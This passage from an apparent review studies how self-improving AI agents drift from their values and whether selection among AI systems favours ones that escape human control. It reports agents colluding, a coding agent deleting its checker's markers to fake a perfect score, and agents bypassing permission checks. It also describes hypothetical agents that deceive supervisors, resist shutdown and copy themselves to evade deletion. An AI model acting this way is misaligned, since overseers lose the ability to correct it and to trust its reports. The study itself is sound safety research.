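| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3, ordinary | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3, trained with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3, trained with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

The specially trained models started with the highest accuracy among the Qwen3 versions and ended with the lowest. A habit that helped on easy problems had carried over to hard ones, where it often failed. But accuracy didn't fall steadily. The DPO model scored 43.3% after two rounds, 52.2% after three and 44.6% after four, so small differences between the final scores mean little.

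Using a tool is a means of getting the right answer, and an agent that stops using it may be misjudging when it helps. Han and colleagues' description of this as an agent abandoning its alignment for self-interest therefore seems too strong for this experiment. The agents also recorded every decision automatically, and Lin and colleagues' definition of a self-evolving agent excludes memory that simply accumulates this way.

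### Habits that spread through a group

Han and colleagues also tested whether agents copy each other's rule-breaking. In a group of eight, each agent chose whether to collude. If enough agents colluded, the colluders' money grew by 20%, but if too few did, they lost 20%. Agents that didn't collude kept what they had. After every round, each agent saw what the others had done and earned.

When four colluders were enough for collusion to succeed, ordinary agents initially chose to collude 76.8% of the time. Training against collusion reduced this to 57.1% with DPO and 35.7% with GRPO. If each agent decided independently at these rates, the chance of at least four colluding, and so of collusion succeeding early, would be about 98% for ordinary agents, 78% with DPO and 31% with GRPO.

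Early successful collusion mattered because other agents imitated it. In one GRPO group, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When collusion needed only two or four agents to succeed, it generally increased over the three rounds. When it needed six or eight, early attempts failed and collusion fell, often almost to zero. The same trained model could therefore end up colluding or not, depending on the threshold and the first few choices. The percentages come from small samples, since they match 43, 32 and 20 out of 56 choices, the number eight agents would make in seven test scenarios.

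In a third experiment, the effect of training did last. Groups of eight agents bargained over a number for six rounds, with some told to push it up and others to push it down. An agent broke its role if it proposed a change in the wrong direction or no change at all. The ordinary Qwen3 model and GPT-4.1-mini broke their roles more often as the rounds went on, but violations stayed consistently low for a version of Qwen3 trained with DPO. Han and colleagues had trained it on 24 bargaining scenarios and tested it on 87 others. Training on similar situations may have helped, although the collusion training had also used situations like those in its test.

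### Agents that change their workflow, tools and code

A system can lose a value even if each of its parts behaves as before. Shao and colleagues used AFlow, a program that searches for better workflows, to improve an agent's score on ordinary coding problems. After 20 rounds, AFlow had changed the workflow from a single step that wrote an answer to three separate attempts and a final step that combined them. The agent's refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the success rate of attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

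Simple arithmetic shows how this harmless-looking workflow could produce the fall in refusals. The original agent refused 36.3% of the time. If each of the three attempts independently refuses at that rate, and the final step always prefers an answer to a refusal, the agent refuses only when all three attempts do, which happens about 4.8% of the time (0.363³). Shao and colleagues measured a similar rate, 5.6%. Part of the match may be luck, because three attempts by the same model are unlikely to be fully independent. But Shao and colleagues did find that the final step tended to choose more detailed answers, even when they were more dangerous.

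The experiments on tools have less to do with value drift. In 25 cases, an agent solved a harmless task, for which it could write a tool, and then got a similar task where security mattered. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second attempts were unsafe because the tool had a weakness or the agent used it carelessly. In another test, agents had to decide whether to adopt software with malicious code hidden inside it. The best model refused the software 7.3% of the time, or 69% of the time when the prompt told it to check for safety. The agents made poor security decisions, but these results don't show that they became worse over successive modifications.

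The best-known agent that rewrites its own code is the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It replaces the Gödel machine's requirement for a proof with tests on programming problems. The agent changes the code around its language model, such as its editing tools and the way it plans its work, but the model itself stays the same.

The system starts with an archive of one simple agent. In each iteration, it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children. The parent analyses its own failures, proposes an improvement and edits a copy of its code. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. The ability to edit code survives because the system checks for it in every generation, just as ASI-Evolve checked that its designs didn't look ahead.

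After 80 iterations, the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A system that always used the original agent to make the changes did worse, as did one that had no archive and always modified its latest version. The improvements also carried over to another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 19% with the original code and 59.5% with the evolved code.

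Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. A rule that accepts only improvements, like the rules used to prevent bad successors, would have rejected them and ended that line. A team that uses such a rule to protect a value may therefore have to reject changes that would have led to better agents later.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents partly by how productive their descendants are. This criterion resembles Harris's measure of a lineage's long-run growth, but here the designers use it to guide the search.

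Zhang and colleagues report no harmful behaviour in the agents from their main experiments. They ran the agents in isolated environments and reviewed the changes. However, they didn't track a value such as refusal from one generation to the next, so we can't tell from the rise in scores whether the agents kept it.

A separate experiment used the system to reduce hallucination. Agents sometimes claimed to have used a tool, for example to run a test, when they hadn't. A checking program detected these false claims using special markers that the agent's code added to the record of its tool use. One agent removed the markers, even though its instructions said not to. The checker then no longer worked, so the agent got a perfect score without doing the task.

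The fitness function stayed the same throughout, but it relied partly on code that the agent could edit. The agent could therefore score well without making progress on hallucination, and selection favoured this. The researchers could discover the trick because they had a record of every change. In AlphaEvolve, by contrast, the code that evaluates a program is outside the blocks that may change.

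### Values that agents can rewrite

In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) put a short statement of values in the instructions of an agent that repeatedly improves a program. In most of their experiments, the agent couldn't change the statement, because the system restored it before every session. In a follow-up, the agent could revise it.

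The statements came from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. "Openness" was an instruction to prefer bold changes, and "conservation" was an instruction to reuse proven methods. "Enhancement" and "transcendence" were another opposing pair. One control group received no value statement, and another received a text of similar length unrelated to the task. The agents used Claude Opus 5 on six programming tasks, with ten runs of 15 sessions for each combination of task and statement.

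With fixed values, an openness run beat a run without values about 69% of the time across all tasks, and a conservation run lost to one about 64% of the time. The unrelated text had no clear effect overall, although it lowered the score on one task. On a contest problem about drawing a polygon, every openness agent ended up with a flexible search over individual cells or a related method, while every conservation agent kept to a simpler search over columns. These choices stayed in the code that later sessions started from.

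Liang and colleagues used the polygon problem to test what happened when agents could revise their values in every session.

| Initial values | Score with fixed values | Score with revisable values |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 |
| None | 550,220 | 552,375 |
| Unrelated text | 549,616 | 542,313 |
| Enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |

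The gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank from about 60,000 to about 20,000. Openness fell (p = 0.009) and conservation rose (p = 0.045). With six comparisons, a strict correction would require p to be below about 0.008, so neither change is conclusive by itself. The gap may have narrowed partly because extreme results tend to be less extreme when an experiment is repeated. That probably doesn't explain most of the narrowing, since every openness run beat every conservation run when the values were fixed.

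Similar scores don't prove that the agents ended up with similar values. On a preliminary reading, the revised statements had grown to several times their original length and become more specific to the task. The agents may have replaced general attitudes with advice about polygons, and different advice can lead to similar scores.

In another experiment, Liang and colleagues rewrote the openness statement as a set of rules, as outcomes to aim for and as traits of character, without changing what it asked for. All three versions were longer than the original and scored lower, between 559,659 and 566,676. Much of the fall in the openness score could therefore come from rewording or extra length rather than a change of values. This explanation fits conservation less well, because its revised version scored higher than any of its three rewrites.

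These agents had no strong reason to protect their statements the way Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent protects its utility function. The statements were advice about how to work, and the agents could see their scores while revising them. The safety rules stayed fixed, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent would also rewrite those.

The statements' effect also depended on which model read them. Openness scored about 60,000 points more than conservation with Opus 5 and about 86,000 more with Sonnet, a cheaper model, but the two scored almost the same with Haiku, which is cheaper still. A team that changed the model could therefore lose the effect even if it kept the text the same.

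### Separating selection, forgetting and noise

To find out which cause is responsible, researchers would need to run several versions of the same experiment. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests at the start. In the main version, a judge chooses the training answers for ten rounds. In a second version, the researchers pick the answers at random and keep everything else the same. In a third, they repeat the tests without training the model.

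| Version | Average refusals after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| No training | 90% |
| Training on randomly chosen answers | 75% |
| Training on the judge's choices | 60% |

In this invented example, forgetting accounts for 15 percentage points and selection for another 15, if the two effects simply add up. Each figure has to be an average over many runs with different random seeds, because noise raises the result in some runs and lowers it in others. Noise mostly cancels out in the average but still causes differences between runs of the same version.

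The project with the judge came closest to this design. It measured the value in all the answers and in the chosen ones, changed the judge, and estimated the noise. Abdi and colleagues' comparison with GRPO shows that a model can learn Countdown without losing its earlier ability, so the loss came from the training method, not the task. Liang and colleagues' ten runs and two control groups are good at separating the effect of a value statement from noise and from the effect of extra text. In most of Shao and colleagues' before-and-after comparisons, the change could have several causes.

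Most of the runs were also short. The agents with memories went through three to six rounds in most experiments, and the longest simulation had 100. Liang and colleagues' agents had 15 sessions, and the Darwin Gödel Machine had 80 iterations. Training runs had hundreds of steps, but each step made a much smaller change. Short runs can reveal a fast loss, but they would easily miss a slow one, since a value that loses 1% of its strength in each round still has 95% of it after five.

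### Refusals, stated values and held objectives

A fall in refusals is a change in behaviour, but it is weak evidence about the model's goals. The AFlow agent refused far less often even though its language model had not changed. In the memory experiments, the unsafe shortcuts never appeared without the memories, so the models still had their original dispositions, but the agents built from them behaved differently.

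When a modified agent stops refusing requests, researchers can look for the cause by putting its model back in the original agent. If the refusals return, the change was in the memory, the prompts or the code. Lin and colleagues note that people can reverse changes to text, but can't precisely undo changes to weights. A team can go back to a saved copy of the weights, but it then loses everything the model has learned since.

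Stated values are even weaker evidence. The insecure coders in the five-week project described their own habits, but a model can describe insecure habits while writing secure code, or the reverse. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, the statement was an instruction, and only the resulting programs showed whether the agent followed it.

To learn which objective a model or agent holds, researchers need situations where different objectives lead to different actions, like the sand in the middle of the cleaning robot's floor. A model that refuses because it recognises dangerous words would accept a harmful request in ordinary language and refuse a harmless one that mentions a virus. A model that tries to prevent harm would do the opposite. Repeating such tests after each round of modification would show whether the objective had changed, even if the overall refusal rate stayed the same.

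## Would selection among AI systems work against human aims?

In nearly all the experiments described so far, researchers wrote the fitness function and decided which models or agents to copy. AI systems also compete outside the laboratory. Companies copy the systems that sell and withdraw those that don't, and programmers build on some published models and ignore others. AI researchers, philosophers and biologists disagree about whether this competition will favour systems that work against people. The idea that it might is almost as old as the theory of evolution. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, quote the novelist Samuel Butler, who predicted in 1863 that machines would one day "hold the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants".

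### Hendrycks's argument

The best-known modern version of this argument comes from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the effect of safety measures, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes from this that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if nobody designs them to be.

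Hendrycks supports the first premise with three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, their differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and their offspring must inherit those differences. These conditions don't require DNA or living cells. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three, because there are many different systems, some do better than others, and developers keep and copy features of the successful ones.

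He then tells a story, which he calls speculative, about how selfish traits could win. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and a less careful company tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has every option the first has, plus illegal ones, so it tends to do better, and rivals have to copy the approach or lose business. Companies also stop checking agents that have gone months without a mistake, and give them vaguer tasks, then access to bank accounts, control over other AI systems and the power to hire and fire. Agents that deceive their supervisors or persuade them against a shutdown last longer. Eventually AI systems develop the next generation themselves, and the original designers' intentions stop mattering.

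Even a small earnings advantage would be enough for one type of agent to spread. Suppose a law-abiding agent earns 100 a month on average, an agent that tries only to avoid getting caught earns 102, and companies copy agents in proportion to their earnings. If 1% of agents start as the second type, half will be after about 232 rounds of copying. That takes 19 years at one round a month but less than ten days at one round an hour, which is why Hendrycks says the number of generations matters more than the time. He thinks millions or billions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime. But if fines cost the second type an average of 3 a month, it earns 99 and its share shrinks, so which type competition favours depends on how effective law enforcement is.

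Hendrycks uses "selfish" in an unusually broad sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts any trait as selfish if it expands AI systems' influence at people's expense. By this definition, a system that helps engineers build more intelligent but less understandable AI has behaved selfishly, although it may have no goal beyond doing the job. The broad definition makes the conclusion easier to reach but weaker, since a population of selfish systems in this sense might contain none that has power as a goal.

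Evolution also produces cooperation, as when animals help relatives, which share their genes, or partners that return the favour. Hendrycks argues that these mechanisms are unlikely to protect people from very advanced AI. Such systems would share no genes with people, and a system that outperformed people at everything would gain little from their favours. He also expects less altruistic systems to outcompete altruistic ones, so it would not be enough for only some developers to build altruistic systems. He suggests designing agents' motivations carefully, constraining what the agents can do, and creating institutions that reward cooperation.

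### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published *Evolvable AI*, by the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They define evolvable AI as systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. They suggest that such systems could bring about a major transition in evolution, a change as fundamental as the origin of multicellular life. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts seven or eight earlier transitions in nearly four billion years.

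The paper separates two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, as they do in a genetic algorithm. In the ecosystem scenario, nobody sets the criteria, and whatever spreads best becomes more common. An example is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Boudry recounts in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that Tierra has produced parasites, parasites of those parasites, deception and arms races without human selection. The programs run in a sandbox, an isolated part of a computer, so they can't spread further.

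The biologists' warning about the ecosystem scenario doesn't depend on AI being highly intelligent. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which is very simple but has evolved to manipulate the mammals it infects. AI systems and people use some of the same resources, so an AI that copied itself efficiently would sooner or later divert resources that people need. Unless control over copying is perfect, attempts to control it favour the systems that can escape, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

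Suppose a million copies of an AI program are spreading without permission, and 100 of them can hide from the software that deletes them. Each sweep deletes 99.9% of ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones. The first sweep leaves about 1,000 ordinary copies and 50 hidden ones. If the survivors multiply at the same rate until there are a million again, the second sweep leaves about 950 ordinary copies and 24,000 hidden ones. The hidden type has gone from 0.01% of the population to 96% in two sweeps.

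Imperfect control can still succeed if it acts quickly and no resistant type exists yet. In the example, three sweeps in a row would almost certainly remove every ordinary copy. Vaccination wiped out smallpox without reaching everybody. But as Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) points out, smallpox is the only human infectious disease that people have eradicated after centuries of trying.

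Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the breeder scenario can go wrong as well. Farmers select cows for milk and sheep for wool, and neither trait helps an animal escape human control. But AI developers select for cognitive ability, and superior cognitive ability has allowed people to control animals. Evolution could also move faster in AI than in biology, because AI systems can pass on what they have learned and improve themselves by design instead of relying on random mutations.

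Their main recommendation is that people keep central control over the reproduction of AI systems, and the institute writes in its summary that this control must be "absolute and complete". In the paper's abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they also propose treating variants of a model as genetic material and changing selection pressures so that deception brings no advantage.

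### Domestication and degrees of Darwinian evolution

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich wrote their paper in response to Hendrycks. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they say the conditions are minimal and that many very different processes meet them. To compare these processes, they use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space, in which each evolving population has a position along several dimensions. Populations near one end are typical cases of natural selection, and those further away are marginal cases.

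Most computer viruses are a marginal case of natural selection because they multiply without mutating, so selection has no new variation to act on. Empires are also a marginal case because some grow faster than others, but few have anything like offspring. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development differs from typical natural selection in several ways.

| Dimension | Typical natural selection | AI development |
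|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Copying errors and the mixing of parents' genes | Unclear, but may include deliberate changes by designers |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large, including complete redesigns |
| Inheritance | From a few parents | Also from unrelated systems, as companies borrow ideas from competitors |
| Direction | Blind | Engineers partly understand what a change will do |

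Other dimensions include how accurately individuals copy themselves, whether small genetic changes usually have small effects on fitness, and how far success depends on an individual's own traits rather than luck. Boudry and Friederich consider direction the most important dimension. They think we can learn less about the outcome from biology when intelligent agents plan more of the changes.

Boudry and Friederich instead compare selection among AI systems to domestication. When people choose which animals breed, the fittest animals are the ones people like best, which may be the docile ones. A gene for fluffy fur can spread among poodles because owners find it appealing. Biologists might call that gene "selfish" in the technical sense that it promotes its own copying, but this doesn't make the poodle selfish. Similarly, they argue, companies and their customers mostly want obedient AI systems,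 so even ruthless market competition need not produce a desire for dominance.

They also compare AI with nuclear energy and aviation, two other commercial technologies with serious risks. The comparison supports their case most where customers can see failures. An airline can lose customers after a crash because the crash is public, but people may keep using an AI system that misleads them if they don't notice.

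The Darwinian dimensions help us judge the analogy with biology, but they don't measure danger. Bacteria pass genes between lineages, which makes their evolution less typically Darwinian but also helps antibiotic resistance spread. A large redesign of an AI system could likewise introduce a harmful trait in one step. Boudry and Friederich's case for optimism therefore rests mainly on who is choosing and what they want.

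They agree with Hendrycks on one point, that very intelligent AI systems could gravely endanger human societies if they "go feral", meaning that they reproduce and compete without human supervision.

### Who controls copying and change

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that the domestication argument assumes central control. Anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its weights) and copy or modify it cheaply. Companies, hobbyists and rivals all influence which versions spread. Boudry quotes them as saying that this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology".

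He replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people with different tastes produced the medieval varieties of crops and the breeds of dogs, without any central programme. He thinks a variety of aims makes it less likely that all AI systems will converge on one selfish type. This argument is convincing for traits that only some users want. But a trait that helps a system under almost any criterion, such as skill at persuading people to keep using it, could spread through all the systems at once.

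Selection can also happen in several stages. A company may select for docility, then a social media platform for engagement and criminals for the ability to attack computers. Boudry accepts this but says the harm then comes from human intentions, as when tobacco companies design cigarettes to be addictive. His argument counters the claim that blind evolution is under way, but it is less reassuring about the outcome, because an addictive cigarette works against the smoker's aims even though it serves the manufacturer's.

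Harris expects people to keep control of AI reproduction, at least at first, but he notes that AI systems already play a substantial and growing part in designing their successors. If this continues, people could still choose which systems to copy while designing a shrinking share of the changes to them.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls evolution Darwinian when selection chooses among existing variants, Lamarckian when successors inherit learned improvements, and agent-directed when agents control how much effort goes into searching for improvements. The domestication argument becomes less reassuring as agent-directed evolution grows. Boudry and Friederich say that large, designed changes make evolution less Darwinian, whether they come from engineers or self-improving AI systems. That may be true, but an AI system would use its foresight to pursue its own objective, which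 could differ from what people want.

### Traits that are useful but weaken control

Boudry denies that a more intelligent system will automatically try to escape. People have selected chess computers for playing strength for decades, and programs that far outplay the best grandmasters are no harder to control than earlier ones. He thinks a desire for dominance has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

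Chess programs show that great ability in one field can exist without any such desire. They are weaker evidence about agents that write software or handle money, because a chess program can only choose moves on a board. An agent with access to its supervisors' computers has many more ways to evade supervision, if it ever has a reason to.

Useful traits can also weaken human control without giving the system any desire. Suppose a task takes 200 steps, and a cautious agent asks a person to approve each one. At a minute per approval, this takes the person more than three hours. A second agent does the same work without asking, so most customers prefer it. Copies of the second agent spread, and people check less of what AI systems do. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) describe this trade-off between usefulness and controllability in *Reply to Boudry*, and Boudry's point about dominance doesn't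 address it.

In their reply, which PNAS published in July 2026 alongside the debate over Boudry's own letter, *Domesticated, not feral*, they also defend the claim that breeding can fail. They argue that evaluators will inevitably judge complex evolved systems by their behaviour, as breeders judge animals, and that such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. Suppose a system fails disastrously once in a million tasks. It has a 97% chance of passing all 30,000 tests in a random sample. If customers then run a million copies, each doing ten tasks a day, about ten disasters will happen every day.

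The number of tests is a serious problem, but "inevitably" may be too strong. One remedy Hendrycks proposes is inspecting systems' internals. If researchers could reliably find a dangerous mechanism by examining a network's weights, they wouldn't have to wait for it to affect behaviour. Nobody can yet do this well enough on large networks for it to replace testing.

The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say that language models already show skill at deception and that, even after ordinary safety training, they keep hidden triggers, which cause unusual behaviour only when a particular cue appears. Boudry thinks most apparent deception comes from the models' ability to continue a story, so a model given a scenario about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI might say. He adds that a Darwinian explanation would require deceptive systems to outcompete honest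 ones over many generations, whereas developers currently retrain deceptive models. He also cites Will Rinehart's argument that models have been scoring better on alignment tests, partly because competition to release new models rewards better alignment tools.

Müller and his co-authors argue that it makes little difference whether deception comes from evolution or training, since either kind gives a system leverage over people. They are right about the immediate risk, but the origin affects how deception will change over time. If selection doesn't favour it, retraining can gradually reduce it. But developers can select only against deception they detect, and Harris's model of rewarded deception shows that selection for approval can favour systems that fool their evaluators. Rising test scores are therefore good evidence against crude misbehaviour, but much weaker evidence against misbehaviour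 the tests miss.

### How near self-sustained copying is

Boudry's letter agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be very dangerous but calls the biologists' view of how near it is "overstated". Much of this disagreement concerns the Darwin Gödel Machine, an archive of coding agents that rewrite their own code. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see it as "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Boudry replies that researchers chose the programming benchmarks that largely determine which agents reproduce, and that none of them reproduces in the wild.

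He is right about the main experiments. But the system's hallucination test gives the other side some support, because one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that its evaluator relied on. The researchers still controlled copying, but the agent had changed what their fitness function measured, which makes the distinction between breeding and an ecosystem less sharp.

Researchers have recently reported that some AI systems can copy themselves without human help, in some cases without authorisation. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this ability didn't evolve but say it makes the ecosystem scenario possible.

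To sustain a population, each copy of an AI system must produce, on average, more than one new copy that survives to copy itself again. If the average is 0.9, a population of 1,000 falls to about 350 after ten generations, and if it is 1.1, the population grows to about 2,600. The average depends on how easily copies obtain computing power and how quickly defenders delete them, which an isolated demonstration of copying doesn't measure. For Darwinian evolution, the copies must also vary and pass their differences on. The evidence shows that systems can copy themselves, which is one of these requirements, but neither side has estimated how close real systems are to an average of one.

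Boudry expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, by accident or through deliberate release. He agrees that attempts to eradicate them would favour resistant types. But he expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a true catastrophe. Parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, and predators rarely kill all their prey. He thinks feral AI would threaten human existence only if it improved too fast for anyone to respond.

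In a footnote, Boudry mentions an important case missing from his examples: humans drove several large animal species to extinction because they were much more intelligent than their prey. He answers that feral AI would face well-behaved AI as well as people. That helps only if the well-behaved systems remain obedient and about as capable as the feral ones.

A reader of his essay adds that feral dogs still differ from wolves in body and behaviour because their ancestors were domesticated, so AI systems bred for docility might stay fairly docile after escaping. This could well be true at first. But among escaped programs, those that shut down when asked would leave fewer copies than those that didn't, and selection would begin to remove docility.

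The biologists had also warned of a "Wuhan moment" for evolvable AI. Boudry objected that the COVID-19 virus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, while AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues agree about the history but say they meant that experts already knew all the plausible routes by which such a disease could reach people, and that stricter regulation could have restricted those routes.

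### What caution requires

Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, an international statement on the environment. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against possible serious or irreversible damage. Müller and colleagues go further and argue that, because some experts consider the collapse of human society possible, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome in the range of expert opinion.

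The declaration supports their first step better than their second. Its wording still requires a measure to be worth its cost, whereas a rule based only on the worst outcome gives no weight to how likely that outcome is. Restrictions could also make the worst outcome more likely if they delay obedient AI and Boudry is right that people will need it to find feral AI.

Boudry and the biologists disagree less about policy than their argument suggests. Boudry thinks governments should probably ban self-replicating AI agents in the wild outright and prevent the conditions that would let AI go feral. The biologists want central control over AI reproduction in general, somewhat like proposals to build all evolving robots in one supervised centre. Complete control of open-weight models would be very hard, because people who have already downloaded the weights can copy them in private.

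Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until they can tell when a system is moving from one to the other. They propose assessing five properties of the whole system, including the software around the model. Applied to the two examples that Boudry compares, the assessment would look roughly like this:

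| Property | Darwin Gödel Machine | Tierra |
|---|---|---|
| Creates new copies by itself | Yes, in a loop that researchers run | Yes |
| Passes changes on | Yes, in the agents' code | Yes, in the programs' code |
| Produces variation | A language model edits the code | Random changes to the code |
| Faces selection | Mainly through human benchmarks | Through competition for computing resources |
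| Can act on the outside world | Restricted by isolation | Restricted by a sandbox |

Both have a working evolutionary loop, and isolation keeps them from spreading. The assessment would therefore identify a risk that an intelligence test would miss, since Tierra's programs are far less capable than any language model. But just counting how many of the five properties are present wouldn't distinguish breeding from an ecosystem. To do that, an assessor also has to look at who or what does the selecting.

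Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools, reward models and changes to the weights. Such a record let the Darwin Gödel Machine's researchers find out how an agent had fooled its evaluator. Release would depend on conditions such as that the agent not deploy itself without supervision, not acquire cloud computing on its own, and undergo shutdown tests in unfamiliar situations. Developers would also have to be able to revoke any variant of an agent.

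Most of these conditions prohibit something rather than require a measurement, which makes them easier to state and perhaps to enforce. The shutdown tests still need a pass mark, which Rana and Singh don't give. They also don't say how much variation or inheritance would turn an agent with a memory into a lineage, so regulators would have to decide that before they could apply the threshold consistently.

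## What can designers do to hold a value fixed, and what does it cost?

Designers can make mutations less disruptive, refuse to copy candidates that violate a value, penalise changes to the parts a value depends on, and keep control of copying. Each measure depends on the quality of the tests or examples it uses, and most slow the search or exclude some designs. Error-correcting storage offers less protection because it preserves a passage of the encoding but not the behaviour that passage produces.

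### Mutations scaled by their effect

The same random change can be harmless in one weight of a large network and ruinous in another. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients*, designed mutations that allow for this. While the parent does its task, the algorithm records a sample of I inputs and the parent's outputs. It can then calculate how much a mutation δ would change those outputs:

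divergence = (1/I) Σᵢ Σₖ (NN(Xᵢ; w)ₖ − NN(Xᵢ; w + δ)ₖ)²

Here w is the parent's weights, and NN(Xᵢ; w)ₖ is the network's kth output for the ith recorded input. This calculation doesn't require the child to attempt the task.

The simplest version picks a random direction for the mutation and then searches for the step size that gives the desired divergence. If one weight is very sensitive, the whole mutation has to shrink, and the other weights hardly change. A better version calculates a sensitivity s for each weight, which measures how strongly the outputs respond to a small change in it, and divides each weight's mutation by its own sensitivity:

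δ_adjusted = δ/s

Suppose the cleaning robot's speed is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is usually 10 and x₂ is usually 0.1. The speed's sensitivities to w₁ and w₂ are then 10 and 0.1. Adding 0.05 to w₁ would change the speed by 0.5, while adding 0.05 to w₂ would change it by only 0.005. Dividing each addition by the weight's sensitivity makes the additions 0.005 and 0.5, and each then changes the speed by 0.05.

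In one test, a network with about 1,300 weights was evolved to detect whether a sequence of four binary digits contained an odd number of 1s. Ordinary mutation solved this in 17 of 20 runs, while two versions of safe mutation based on sensitivity solved it in all 20, in less time. When the researchers mutated the finished networks again, safe mutations preserved significantly more of their performance. In a maze task, safe mutation succeeded more often than ordinary mutation with networks of up to 101 layers or about a million weights, although every method succeeded less often as the number of layers grew.

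No version was best at everything. The one that needs the least computation adds up positive and negative effects, so a weight that raises the speed by 3 in one room and lowers it by 3 in another appears to have no effect. That version worked best on the largest networks but did no better than ordinary mutation on a smaller one.

Safe mutation protects the network's behaviour, and therefore its held objective, only in the recorded situations, and it can do harm in others. Suppose the test rooms contain no cats, so the robot's cat detector stays close to zero. The weights leading from the detector then have almost no measured sensitivity, say 0.001, and dividing a mutation of 0.05 by that sensitivity increases it to 50. Unless the program sets a minimum sensitivity, mutations this large will wreck the robot's response to cats while leaving its cleaning intact. The team could prevent this by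 adding recordings of cats to the sample. It would also have to compare each robot with the founder, since small changes from parent to child can add up.

### Constraints and weighted scores

A team that wants robots to avoid cats could subtract a penalty from the score for each collision. Suppose the penalty is 20 points and the robots evolve a new brush that collects more dirt.

| Robot | Dirt (grams) | Cat collisions per run | Dirt minus penalty | Allowed to reproduce under a constraint |
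|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, old brush | 40 | 0 | 40 | Yes |
| Careless, old brush | 46 | 0.5 | 36 | No |
| Careful, new brush | 52 | 0 | 52 | Yes |
| Careless, new brush | 64 | 0.5 | 54 | No |

With the old brush, a careless robot collects 6 more grams of dirt than a careful one but loses 10 points, so careful robots win. With the new brush, it collects 12 more grams and loses the same 10 points, so careless robots win. A larger penalty would only raise the amount of extra dirt a careless robot needs to collect to win. A constraint instead excludes every robot that hits a cat in the tests before the algorithm compares scores, so no amount of dirt can make up for a collision.

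*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends the same approach for agents that modify themselves. In its example, a coding agent finds a way round a permission check, stores the trick as a reusable skill and gets a high score. A security check during selection would keep the trick out of later versions.

A constraint puts part of the intended value into the selection rule, but it can exclude only the violations that the tests reveal. Suppose each robot has n test runs with a cat, and a careless type hits the cat in a fraction p of runs. If carelessness brings 10% more offspring to those that pass, the careless type spreads when

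1.1 × (1 − p)ⁿ > 1

In a test of ten runs, a robot that hits the cat in 5% of runs passes only 60% of the time, and its type dies out. One that hits it in 0.5% of runs passes 95% of the time, and its type grows by about 4.6% per generation relative to careful robots. To keep every type that hits the cat more than once in 10,000 runs from spreading, the team would need to run each robot about 950 times per generation. *Masked Erosion* (2026) adds that tests can miss the loss of a redundant safeguard, because another safeguard still prevents the failure.

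The team also has to anticipate the harm. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* calls it unrealistic, or at best tedious, to write every possible side effect into a fitness function, because people use so much background knowledge to judge what is acceptable. Simulated worlds make this worse because they usually contain only walls and the objects the task needs, so a robot has nothing valuable to break. The paper suggests penalising any change to the surroundings, or accepting a good enough score rather than seeking the highest. The penalty would need care with a cleaning robot, whose job is to change the room.

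### Penalties for losing old abilities

Instead of listing forbidden outcomes, designers can start from what a system already does well and penalise changes that would damage it. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, call their version Capability-Preserving Evolution (CPE). When the agent meets new tasks, CPE looks for the version R that minimises

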